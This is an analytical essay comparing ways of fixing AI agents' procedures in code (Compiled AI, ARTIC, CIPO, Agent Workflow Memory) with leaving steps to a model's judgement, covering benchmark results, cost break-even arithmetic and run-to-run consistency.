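One production workflow diagnoses memory failures on Java servers by taking a snapshot of the memory, which briefly freezes the server. About six times a quarter, the workflow did this to a server that was still handling users' traffic. The programmers added a single check to the code that blocks the snapshot until the server is out of service, and the number fell to zero. There was no control group, but the check is a convincing explanation for the drop because it blocks the action directly.

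Moving a procedure into code helps less if one step still contains all the difficult decisions. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that refers patients to complex care if they have a high risk score *or* have recently needed acute care. An agent may misread this as requiring both. A program can make the same mistake if it gives the whole file and the whole rule to one model call. Their compiler, ARTIC, breaks such a step into smaller ones and gives each only the information it needs. Across 488 problems from 11 professional workflows, agents' solve rate was 28 percentage points higher with ARTIC's versions than with the original text.

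### From a specification to static code

In XY-Corp's *Compiled AI*, which Geert Trooskens and eight colleagues presented in 2026, a model still writes the program, but it does so before deployment. Sampling happens at that single stage instead of in every run, so developers can test the result before anyone relies on it.

A developer starts with a written specification of the inputs, steps and rules. The system selects a template and ready-made modules for jobs such as database access, and the model writes only the business logic that connects them. The finished code must then pass four gates:

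1. **Security:** scanners look for known vulnerabilities and for passwords left in the code.
2. **Syntax:** automated tools check that the code is well formed and handles data types consistently.
3. **Execution:** the code runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment.
4. **Accuracy:** the system compares the outputs with correct answers prepared in advance.

If the code fails, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to five attempts. Code that passes all four gates runs as ordinary software.

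Other systems leave different amounts of work to the model. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) turns a web task into a file that an engine runs without model calls. *COVENANT* (2026) turns written instructions into a graph of permitted moves between steps. In *Compile, Then Page* (2026), a program keeps track of the procedure while the model talks to the customer, calls tools and judges evidence.

Compiled AI can work without a model at run time or with narrow calls where a step requires understanding text. XY-Corp illustrates the narrow calls with prior authorisation, in which a health insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The treatment here is a GLP-1 agonist, a type of drug for diabetes and obesity. The workflow has four phases:

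1. The model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, their A1c (a measure of average blood sugar), their body mass index (BMI), and whether the treatments the insurer requires first have failed.
2. Code checks that the A1c is between 3 and 20. If it isn't, the case goes to a person.
3. Code approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes. Otherwise it approves only if the BMI is at least 30 and the earlier treatments have failed. It denies all other requests.
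4. Code records the decision and the version of the rules.

Two patients with the same values in these fields will always get the same decision, and an auditor can trace a denial to a particular line of code. But the decision can still be wrong if the model fills in a field incorrectly. For example, if the notes mention that a patient's mother has diabetes and the model records the diagnosis as the patient's own, the code will approve the request, and no range check will catch the error.

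The example also shows how code can omit a rule in the specification. The specification requires a BMI between 10 and 100, but the main workflow code doesn't check this. It does check the A1c, which the coverage decision doesn't use. The code that extracts the fields may contain the BMI check. If it doesn't, the accuracy gate would need a test case with an invalid BMI, such as 300, to expose the omission, because it can catch only errors that its test cases cover.

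Experiments support checking compiled workflows before use, though the checks are imperfect. ARTIC's performance fell by 16 points when Xu and colleagues removed the part that compares the compiled workflow with the original instructions. XY-Corp's security gate caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs and blocked none of 20 safe ones.

### The function-calling test

XY-Corp tested Compiled AI on 400 cases from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark of how well models turn requests into function calls. In a sample case from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user asks for the chance of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The correct answer is one call to a probability function, with 20, 5 and 0.6 in the right places.

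Compiled AI completed 384 of the 400 cases, or 96%. The compiled routines were 100% reproducible, meaning the same input always gave the same output. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, was 95% reproducible when called directly at temperature zero. The median response took 4.5 milliseconds with compiled code and about two seconds with the model.

XY-Corp also claims "100% reliability" for successfully compiled routines. That figure leaves out the 16 cases that failed during compilation. If the accuracy gate used the same correct answers as the test, every routine that passed the gate had already passed the test. Even 384 successes on new cases would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. The gate is still useful because it fails the build when an answer is wrong, so the developer can see an error that users might not notice.

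A method can give the same result every time and still be wrong. XY-Corp's results for this test don't include the direct model's success rate, so readers can't tell which method was right more often.

Single function calls also involve little control flow. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) explains that the leaderboard's simple Python category requires one call to one function. XY-Corp doesn't name the category it used but describes the inputs as clearly defined, with unambiguous answers.

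Longer tasks can vary more between runs. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared repeated runs of open models on 800 multi-turn conversations from the same leaderboard, at near-zero temperature. Between 22 and 147 conversations (3% to 18%) switched between passing and failing, even though nothing relevant had changed. Fixing the control flow could therefore help more on long tasks than on single calls, but long tasks also have more branches to specify.

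The researchers have a commercial interest in the result. *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, by de Brouwer and de Brouwer, identifies Lamara de Brouwer, one of the nine Compiled AI authors, as co-founder and chief technology officer of XY.AI. The company sells automation for healthcare billing, document processing and scheduling, according to KVIA's *More and better patient care*. XY-Corp has published its code and benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

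### When compiling pays for itself

Compiling a routine in the function-calling test took 9,600 tokens. A direct model call took 552, while the compiled routine used none at run time. The two methods have therefore used the same number of tokens after n uses, where:

552n = 9,600, so n ≈ 17.4

After 17 uses, the direct calls have taken 9,384 tokens, slightly fewer than compilation. After 18, they have taken 9,936, which is more than compilation. After 1,000, they have taken 552,000, about 57 times as many as the compiled routine.

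A routine that still calls the model takes longer to pay off. If compiling takes G tokens, a direct call takes d and each run of the compiled routine takes r, the break-even point is:

n = G / (d − r)

If compilation used the same number of tokens, a routine that used 400 tokens per run would break even after about 63 uses, and one that used 552 or more per run would never break even.

The break-even point in money is less certain because XY-Corp charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. A direct call costs about 2.2 cents, while 9,600 tokens cost between 14 cents (if all are input) and 72 cents (if all are output). Compiling would pay off after 7 to 34 uses.

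These calculations leave out human work, which could easily cost more than the tokens. Someone has to write the specification and test answers and update them when the rules change. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one hour costs as much as about 4,700 direct calls. The time needed will vary with the procedure. Three of Qiu and colleagues' blueprints ranged from 87 to 332 lines. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an agent's help, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue.

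### Fixing the order without fixing the judgement

XY-Corp's second test used 5,680 invoices and similar business documents from a dataset built to test how well software extracts information from such documents (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023, *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*). The software had to find key fields, such as the invoice number and total, and the details of each item billed.

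XY-Corp compiled two versions. One used only fixed text patterns, which find a value by the characters in and around it. The other fixed the prompts, the output format and the order of the steps, but called the model to read the document.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Compiled control flow with model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
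| Direct model use | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Both compiled versions run the steps in a fixed order, but one also replaces the model's reading of each invoice with text patterns, which lowered accuracy on key fields by almost 60 points. The patterns found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of currency amounts, because invoices present these in many different ways. Recognising which company is the customer also requires understanding the document.

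The other comparison keeps the model's judgement and changes the control flow around it. Accuracy on key fields was the same with compiled control flow, which fixes the order of steps, as with direct model use. Reading an invoice doesn't require a long sequence of decisions, so there was little for a fixed order to improve.

The compiled version scored 5.9 points higher on line items. It checked the format of the model's answers and retried when they were invalid, so the gain may come from the checks and retries rather than the order of the steps. The retries also made its speed less predictable. They affected about 10% of documents and raised the average time to 10.3 seconds, with a maximum of 183 seconds.

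The 80.0% figure isn't comparable with scores on the official DocILE leaderboard. XY-Corp counted a field as correct if the text matched exactly, while Šimsa and colleagues rank systems by whether they locate the right part of the page.

### Changing only who controls the steps

The choice of control flow can matter more when translating old software, because a program may need several rounds of testing and repair. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) compared two ways of using a model to translate programs into Python from COBOL, a language still common in banks and governments. In one, code fixed the order of tools, tests and retries, while in the other, the model decided what to do next and when to stop. Both used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs.

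Lwin and Kumar ran each translation repeatedly and measured accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the translated program gave the correct output. They also took the fifth percentile of each program's accuracy across runs, to show how accurate the translations were in bad runs. A run counted as a full success only if the translated program ran without errors and passed all its tests.

| Model | Average accuracy: code / model in control | Fifth-percentile accuracy: code / model in control | Full success: code / model in control |
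|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% / 96.4% | 95.9% / 95.6% | 90.2% / 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% / 96.4% | 96.2% / 95.8% | 91.0% / 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% / 95.8% | 95.1% / 94.1% | 87.2% / 90.6% |

Code control gave slightly better accuracy, including in bad runs, and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens per successful translation. Lwin and Kumar conclude that it is steadier and cheaper. However, it improved accuracy by at most one point, while model control raised the rate of full success by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Full success matters more to a bank that needs a program to pass every test. Model control may have achieved it more often because the model can respond to a failed test by choosing a different repair or continuing for longer.

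## The case for keeping the model's judgement inside the routine

A third group of researchers accept that agents repeat the same sequences of tool calls, but doubt that most of these sequences can run from start to finish without a decision from the model. They would fix a routine's structure and leave some choices inside it to the model.

A fixed sequence of actions can fail when one step depends on what a website shows after the previous step. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of booking a flight. An agent that has booked many flights could enter the cities and dates with one composite action, but when a user types "New York", many websites open a list of nearby airports and wait for a choice. The composite action fails because its code has to pick an airport without seeing the list.

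### How often a routine needs a decision

In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues looked for such decisions in successful runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve many different tools. Several sequences of calls appeared more than 100 times, but most of the frequent sequences could not run as a fixed pipeline because they required choosing between several search results, working out which earlier output a later call needed, or recovering from a failed step. For example, an agent that lists a folder and then reads a file has to decide which file to read.

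They also compared the two kinds of action at particular points in a task. The composite action was better in 37% of these states, the atomic tool was better in 21%, and the two were comparable in the other 42%. An agent would therefore choose the worse action about a fifth of the time if it always took the composite action, and more than a third of the time if it never did.

Ordinary training did not teach models to recognise the states where composite actions help. Li and colleagues trained one model to imitate successful runs and another by rewarding it for good runs. Both could use composite actions, but neither clearly used them more in the states where they helped.

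### The utility problem

Planning researchers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson extended STRIPS, an early robot planner, so that it could store a finished plan, replace its specific details with parameters, and reuse it as a single "macro action". The planner could use all or part of a stored plan.

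A planner that stores every plan can end up slower than one that stores none, because it has to consider each stored plan before using any. Researchers came to call this the utility problem. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, described a program that kept a fragment of a plan only if it was used often or helped with a difficult part of a problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the general condition that the total time saved by using stored knowledge must exceed the total time spent checking whether it applies.

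The arithmetic is clearest for a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions. With b actions available at each step and a plan of d steps, it faces up to bᵈ sequences. As Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, explain, macros increase the number of choices at every step. If m macros shorten the plan to d′ steps, they reduce the search only when:

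(b + m)^d′ < b^d

Suppose a planner has four actions and needs a plan of 12 steps, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. Adding four macros doubles the choices at each step to eight. If the macros shorten the plan to eight steps, the number of sequences stays the same, since 8⁸ equals 4¹². If they shorten it only to nine steps, the number rises to about 134 million.

An agent doesn't search in this way. It picks one tool at each step, so a longer tool list costs it reading time and perhaps accuracy. Suppose the model makes n decisions without composite actions, each with a small chance e of error, and n′ decisions with them, each with a chance e′. If any error ruins the task, the composite actions raise the chance of success roughly when:

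e′ / e < n / n′

For example, an agent that goes from ten decisions to eight becomes more reliable as long as its error rate per decision, initially 2%, stays below 2.5%. When a composite action removes few decisions, even slight confusion can outweigh the benefit and make the agent less reliable, even if the routine itself runs perfectly.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a paper from planning research, describes a learning method whose rules provably take no more computation to use than the problem solving they replace, but a language model comes with no such guarantee.

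### How CIPO builds composite actions

The method that Li and colleagues propose is also called CIPO, short for Counterfactual Imagination Policy Optimization. It first looks for recurring sequences, using a procedure borrowed from byte-pair encoding, which builds a language model's tokens by repeatedly joining letters that often occur together:

1. Take the successful runs and reduce each call to the name of the tool and the names of its arguments. Calls that read two different files then look the same.
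2. Count every pair of neighbouring calls. Replace the most frequent pair with a single new symbol wherever it occurs.
3. Count again, treating the new symbol as one call. Later rounds can therefore build longer sequences out of shorter ones.
4. Stop after 50 rounds, or earlier if no allowed pair occurs at least three times. No sequence may contain more than six calls.
5. Discard sequences that rarely occur in the final version of the runs, including those that later rounds have absorbed.

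Suppose an agent lists a folder and then immediately reads a file on 40 occasions, and reads a file and then immediately writes one on 25. In 20 cases it does all three in a row. A simple count would produce three overlapping routines: "list, read", "read, write" and "list, read, write". CIPO first joins "list" and "read" into one symbol. That leaves five separate cases of "read" followed by "write", and 20 in which the new symbol is followed by "write". The next round joins the new symbol and "write" into the three-call routine.

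The limit on rounds keeps the list of tools short. Li and colleagues found that success rose as they increased the limit from 10 to 50, then fell at 100 and 200, when the extra routines were increasingly redundant. This decline is an example of the utility problem in a language model.

The next stage turns each sequence into a tool the model can call. CIPO checks whether an earlier step can supply each argument; if so, code passes the value along, and otherwise the model provides it. In a routine that fetches a PDF's details and then reads some of its pages, the model provides the file's location and the page range, because the details don't show which pages matter for the task.

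When a step returns several items, the model also chooses a selection rule, such as taking the first item, taking the second or applying a filter. It has to choose the rule when it calls the routine, before it has seen the items, which limits how much judgement it can use. On the flight website, it could tell the code to take the first airport on the list, but it would need the atomic tools to read the list before deciding.

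When a step fails, the routine stops and returns control to the model, along with a record of the completed steps, their results and the reason for stopping. Li and colleagues call this a soft interruption. If the folder turns out to be empty, the record shows that the listing worked but found no file to read, so the model can look elsewhere without starting again. But the routine stops only when a step can't continue, so it keeps going if the selection rule picks the wrong file and that file opens normally.

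### Teaching the model to choose

Much of the model's judgement in CIPO goes into choosing between the composite action and the atomic tools. Training improves that choice by trying both from the same point.

The model first attempts a task twice. In each attempt, CIPO finds the first point where the other kind of action was possible, goes back to it and makes the swap. If the model had called a routine that writes a script and runs it, the new branch only writes the script, and the model then decides what to do next. If the model had called an atomic tool, the branch uses the shortest suitable routine that contains that tool. The model completes the task from there, and CIPO compares the rewards of the two versions:

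Δ = reward of the branch − reward of the original attempt

It multiplies Δ by 0.15, limits the result to between −0.10 and 0.10, then adds it to the branch's reward and subtracts it from the original's. For example, if the original attempt earned 0.60 and the branch 0.90, the adjustment is 0.045. The rewards become 0.555 and 0.945, which widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.39. The model then learns from all four attempts at the task and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored above the group's average.

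A single comparison is weak evidence, because the model samples its later steps in both versions and either might go better by luck. The method therefore averages over many comparisons. It also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible once an agent has sent a real email.

The reward is also based mainly on how closely the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, and no part of it measures whether the agent finished the task. It adds smaller bonuses for relevant composite actions and, once the agent has made enough progress, for making fewer decisions. When two versions are otherwise equally good, this reward can favour the one with the composite action. Training may therefore teach the agent a general preference for composite actions as well as better judgement about when to use them.

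Li and colleagues compare the model's use of composite actions with a reference level. If the routines could cover a share c of all atomic calls, and each replaces m calls on average, then using them wherever possible would make this share of decisions composite:

(c / m) / (c / m + 1 − c)

If routines cover 40% of calls and each composite action replaces two calls, composite actions would make up 25% of all actions. During training on Toolathlon, the CIPO model's share moved towards its reference level, while the share for a model with the same routines but no paired comparisons stayed near its starting point. Reaching the reference level isn't a goal in itself, because the formula doesn't account for whether the composite action suits the situation.

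### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested CIPO with two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Toolathlon's tasks are the longest, at about 13.5 tool calls each. TRAJECT-Bench's tasks take about six calls, and the benchmark checks whether those calls form a coherent sequence. Toucan's tasks take only about three calls, but the agent has to choose from more than 15,000 tools.

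They also tested a dozen other methods. The table gives the success rates of four, including ReAct (the plain step-by-step loop) and AWO, which bundles frequent sequences without training the model to choose between them.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | AWO | Agent Workflow Memory | CIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, Qwen | 22.73% | 15.96% | 6.15% | 30.78% |
| Toolathlon, Llama | 25.41% | 19.72% | 8.66% | 40.55% |
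| Toucan, Qwen | 32.68% | 20.34% | 1.05% | 35.50% |
| Toucan, Llama | 34.22% | 18.05% | 0.44% | 41.32% |
| TRAJECT-Bench, Qwen | 30.96% | 17.41% | 1.85% | 32.00% |
| TRAJECT-Bench, Llama | 23.58% | 15.68% | 3.06% | 38.75% |

AWO did worse than ReAct in all six settings. Its success rate averaged 17.9%, against 28.3% for ReAct. That gap is about four standard errors if the settings are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. With AWO, the model made 14% fewer decisions than the number of atomic calls it triggered. CIPO's reduction was similar, at 15.5%, but its success rate was twice as high as AWO's. Under the formula above, a 14% reduction in decisions improves reliability only if the chance of error per decision rises by less than about 16%, and the rise could easily be larger for small models using unfamiliar tools.

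The result is weaker evidence against AWO than it looks, because Li and colleagues describe a simpler version. Theirs finds repeated sequences in successful runs and turns them into tools when it can work out the inputs. Abuzakuk and colleagues relied on an expert to write merging rules and pick a handful of practical tools from the candidates.

Almost every other method also did worse than ReAct. Excluding CIPO, the comparison covers 11 alternatives to ReAct in six settings, and the alternative scored higher in only three of the 66 results. Either small models perform badly with almost any added tools or instructions, or the adapted versions of these methods were weaker than the originals. In both cases, AWO's failure here doesn't show that composite actions would harm a stronger model.

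CIPO had the highest success rate in every setting, though on TRAJECT-Bench with Qwen it was only half a point ahead of the runner-up, a tool-use method called ToolLLM. But CIPO also had training that ReAct and AWO lacked. A comparison between trained agents gives a better idea of what the paired choices added:

| Training | Lenient judge, all settings | Strict judge, all settings | Toolathlon's own checks |
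|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with composite actions | 22.9% | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Rewards, atomic tools only | 26.7% | 19.6% | 14.8% |
| Rewards, with composite actions | 29.3% | 21.4% | 17.7% |
| Rewards and paired comparisons (CIPO) | 36.5% | 27.7% | 25.2% |

Under the lenient judge, adding composite actions raised success by 2.6 points overall but lowered it in one of the six settings. The overall gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Adding the paired comparisons raised success by a further 7.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors. This supports the claim that success depends less on having composite actions than on using them at the right time.

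Training may exaggerate the gain. Plain ReAct, which was not trained, averaged 28.3%, more than the agent trained with atomic tools only. CIPO was ten points ahead of that trained agent but only about eight points ahead of plain ReAct.

Other versions show that the design of the routines mattered about as much as the choice between them. When Li and colleagues kept the branches but removed the reward for the better choice, success fell to 31.7%. It fell to 31.1% when they replaced the routines, which had selection rules and soft interruptions, with bare sequences of calls.

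A language model judged the first column of results and the comparison with AWO. It could award full, partial or no success, and partial success counted. Its instructions were to assess the agent's strategy, overlook tool errors if the call was reasonable, and "be tolerant of small models". The second and third columns use stricter measures, which lower every score but keep the order the same. For the second, a different model judged the runs without being told which method produced them, and only full success counted. For the third, software checked whether the agent had left files and other data in the required state. Li and colleagues published no results on either stricter measure for ReAct or AWO, so the finding that AWO does worse than a plain agent still depends on the lenient judge.

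The published margins of error for success are also too narrow for comparing methods. CIPO's 30.78% on Toolathlon with Qwen has a margin of 1.65 points, which is how much the score varied when the judge marked the same 100 runs five times. The score could vary more with a different 100 tasks, since the standard error from sampling tasks is about 4.6 points.

### Keeping the routine as text

An older approach leaves every decision to the model and stores the routine as advice. In Agent Workflow Memory, a language model reads an agent's past runs and writes out the parts that could be reused, called workflows. It replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each workflow has a short description and steps, and each step describes the state of the page, the reasoning and the action to take. The agent's prompt includes these workflows in later tasks.

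The system can learn as it works. After each task, a second model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system creates new workflows only from runs judged successful. An agent that has learned to find a place on a map by name can reuse those steps to look up its postcode, then save the longer procedure as a new workflow. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises this design for ignoring failed runs, which might also contain lessons.

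On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks with workflows. An agent given the same page descriptions but no workflows completed 15.0%, or 23.5% when it also saw each page's code. With workflows, the agent took an average of 5.9 steps per task instead of 7.9. Workflows offered as advice can therefore shorten a run without taking any particular decision away from the model, presumably because the agent spends less time exploring.

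Many WebArena tasks share a template, such as the same question about different products, so a workflow from one task could almost solve the next. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tested the agent on a subset with only one task from each template. It still scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% without workflows.

They also turned the same workflows into callable actions, which allows a direct comparison between advice and code. On Mind2Web, a benchmark that compares each of the agent's actions with a reference solution, adding the callable versions to the written ones raised the share of correct steps from 45.1% to 46.4%. The share of tasks with every step correct fell from 4.8% to 3.6%, but both task success rates are so low that the drop may be only a few tasks. The agent called the new actions in just 18.5% of tasks, so the experiment provides limited evidence of how well they work.

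Written advice has a milder version of the problem with fixed sequences. On Mind2Web, workflows helped the agent find the right button or text box more often, but its score for choosing what to do with that element fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes followed a workflow when the page required a different action. But an agent following advice sees the list of airports before it acts, so it has a chance to depart from the workflow.

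In Li and colleagues' tests, Agent Workflow Memory scored between 0.4% and 8.7%, far below ReAct. The original study used GPT-4, a much larger model, and gave it workflows from the website it was working on. Small models may be unable to use long written procedures, but such a complete reversal of the original result could also come from how the method was adapted for these tests.

### Fixing the route and leaving the steps to an agent

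ARTIC, the compiler that splits written procedures into smaller steps, fixes more in advance than CIPO does. Code chooses the next step, and each step has declared inputs and outputs. Within a step, an agent can still follow instructions in ordinary language. Before the next step starts, code checks that the output has the required form and content.

In ARTIC's patient-referral example, the agent has to choose between a complex-care programme and a chronic-disease programme. In the referral letter, the doctor asks for chronic care, but the patient has recently had acute heart failure, which should lead to complex care. An agent that sees all the documents may follow the letter. ARTIC gives the step that decides on complex care only the risk score and the record of recent treatment, so the letter can't affect that decision.

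The compiler finds steps that need splitting by estimating how many branches each step contains, how much text the agent must read, and how much information the agent would need to keep if it had to summarise its context partway through. It weighs these against the overhead of storing more intermediate results.

Splitting difficult steps seems to matter more than putting the procedure into code. In the medical domain, GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, solved 48% of cases by following the original text. It solved 80% with a compiled workflow that had passed a check against the text, but only 48% when Xu and colleagues removed step splitting from the compiler.

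ARTIC's 28-point average improvement over the original text therefore comes from fixed order, narrower context and simpler decisions together. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash show how much the improvement varied between domains. The middle column is for a program that a coding agent wrote directly from the procedure, with model calls where the agent judged them necessary.

| Domain | Original text | Directly written program | ARTIC |
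|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 48% | 12% | 88% |
| Customer service | 52% | 48% | 88% |
| Know your business | 48% | 66% | 64% |
| Warehouse inspection | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all 11 domains | 62% | 73% | 85% |

Most of ARTIC's lead over the directly written program comes from the medical and customer-service domains. Across the other nine domains, ARTIC averages 84% and the directly written program 82%. Xu and colleagues found that the directly written programs often relied on simple rules, such as keyword matching, which worked well in some domains. Keeping an agent inside the steps may be worthwhile only where such rules fail.

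ARTIC may also rely on the agent less than its design suggests. In five of the 11 domains, its workflows scored exactly the same with three different models. Its steps can contain ordinary code as well as calls to an agent, so code may have decided most of the cases in those domains.

Success depended less on which model ran the workflow when it was compiled than when the model used the original text. Across six models, success in the medical domain ranged from 72% to 88% with ARTIC and from 28% to 60% with the text. The six models either all succeeded or all failed on 80% of cases with ARTIC, compared with 48% with the text. When one model attempted every case ten times, the chance that all ten attempts at a case succeeded was about 72% with ARTIC and 16% with the text. The domain has only 25 cases, so each one accounts for four percentage points and the ranges are rough, but the gap between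 them is too large for a few cases to explain.

ARTIC starts from procedures that people have written, whereas CIPO and AWO start from recorded runs. ARTIC's compiler only has to preserve the written rule that either a high risk score or recent acute treatment qualifies a patient for complex care. ARTIC's results therefore can't show whether a system could recover that rule from past referrals.

Some decisions remain difficult even in a well-designed step. In the "know your business" procedure, the agent must decide whether a mismatch between a company's name, website, address and email is an ordinary typing error or a sign of a made-up business. ARTIC can show the agent only those four details, but the procedure's only guidance is to use experience. ARTIC's workflows solved between 62% and 64% of these cases.

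Compiling made one model much worse at warehouse inspection. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the three models in the main comparison, solved 80% of cases from the original text but only 50% with ARTIC. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in this domain to the judgement that inspection requires. But Qwen evidently had much of that judgement when it read the whole procedure, so the compiled version may have settled in advance a decision that the model would have made better itself.

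## Does fixing the steps make an agent more predictable?

A composite action makes one part of a run identical every time, but the agent won't necessarily succeed more often, and its runs may not even look more alike overall.

### The arithmetic of chained decisions

Suppose a task needs five decisions and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%.

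If a composite action replaces the five decisions, the model still has to decide to call it, which it also gets right 98% of the time. If the routine is right with probability c, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98c, which is better than 90.4% only if c exceeds 92.2%.

That threshold is 0.98⁴, because the routine has to do better than the four decisions it saves. A routine that saves m decisions has to be right more often than qᵐ, where q is the model's accuracy per decision. The more accurate the model, the better the routine has to be:

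| Model's accuracy per decision | Five decisions all right | Routine helps if it is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

A routine that is right 95% of the time would help the model with 98% accuracy but harm the one with 99.9%. The accuracy the routine needs also rises if choosing the composite action is harder than making the decisions it replaces. If the 98% model chose correctly only 95% of the time, the routine would have to be right more than 95.1% of the time.

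Real agents' errors are not independent. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of long, multi-tool tasks. For each task, Lee counted a tool as usual if more than half of the successful runs had used it. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

When mistakes cluster like this, more runs contain no mistakes. If the 98% model's mistakes clustered as strongly as Lee's unusual calls, it would get all five decisions right 92.1% of the time, and the routine would need to be right more than 94.0% of the time. This is only an illustration, since an unusual call isn't always a mistake, but it suggests that assuming independence makes composite actions look slightly better than they are.

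Longer runs seem to vary more. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems and reports five runs of each of six scenarios. Scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Six scenarios are too few to show whether the number of steps caused this or the longer scenarios were harder.

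### Consistent success and consistent failure

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task passes eight runs in a row 16.8% of the time. An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks, and always fails the rest, passes all eight runs on 80% of tasks. But if someone notices each failure and the failed attempt did no harm, one retry raises the first agent's success rate to 96% while leaving the second's at 80%. Fixing the steps makes an agent more like the second one, so it is most valuable when nobody can check the result or try again.

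How consistently existing agents perform across repeated runs varies between benchmarks. On *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research problems, one agent solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs but only seven in all three. On *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task gave the same result in every repeated run. Most of the variation came from eight tasks in which timing mattered.

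Lee's data show how much an agent could gain from consistency alone. They cover 2,286 combinations of model and task, with three runs each. The model failed all three runs in 65.0% of combinations, passed all three in 12.5%, and had mixed results in the other 22.5%. The average success rate was 23.6%.

Suppose a developer could make each mixed combination always repeat its more common result. Every combination would then be perfectly consistent, but the average success rate would be 23.4%, almost the same as before. If each mixed combination repeated a successful run instead, the average would rise to 35.0%. This gain depends on having a successful run to repeat, so it can't help the 65.0% of combinations that had none.

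### How scattered errors become shared ones

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 document requests a month and has an independent 2% chance of picking the wrong employee on each one. It will send 20 wrong documents a month on average, and usually between 11 and 29. If the company instead uses a composite action that has a 2% chance of containing a fault that affects every request, the expected number of wrong documents is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

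Most faults affect only some requests. The rule that takes the first search result, for example, can fail only when employees share a name.

Shared errors are easier to reproduce and repair than random ones. A tester would have to run the same request 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a random error that occurs in 2% of runs. One test with two Alices is enough to expose the faulty rule, and once someone corrects the code, it stays corrected. But the tester has to think of that case, because any number of tests with unique names would pass.

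Some common safeguards also stop working. A retry repeats the error unless it uses the atomic tools instead or is passed to a person. Comparing several runs doesn't help either, because they will all produce the same wrong answer.

In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system they developed at the company Pheo. It answers common questions about a database with stored queries that have blanks for values such as a name or category. When asked how many "product-category support tickets" had been resolved, the system chose the right query but entered "product-category" instead of "product". It therefore answered 0 instead of 19, and nothing in the output indicated an error. Weber and Taneja warn that an agent can repeat bad habits as reliably as good ones.

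### Which differences between runs matter

Two runs can differ in the tools they call or in the arguments they pass to them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured these differences separately. Each of six models made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and sending an email, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

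For each pair of runs, Yagubyan calculated:

tool-sequence similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

argument consistency = (argument values that both calls share) / (all distinct argument values in the two calls)

Suppose an agent doing the passport task searches once before fetching the document in one run and twice in another. The runs differ by one edit and the longer one has three calls, so their similarity is 0.67. If two calls have the same employee identifier but one uses "passport" and the other "Passport", they share one of three distinct values and score 0.33.

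Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69, so runs usually used similar tools in a similar order but varied more in the arguments they passed. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Even the hard tasks averaged only about three calls, so this figure is less informative than it would be for longer tasks.

Differences in tool sequence predicted failure. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Argument consistency correlated only weakly with success (0.12), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. At face value, this supports composite actions, because they fix the sequence and leave only some of the arguments to the model.

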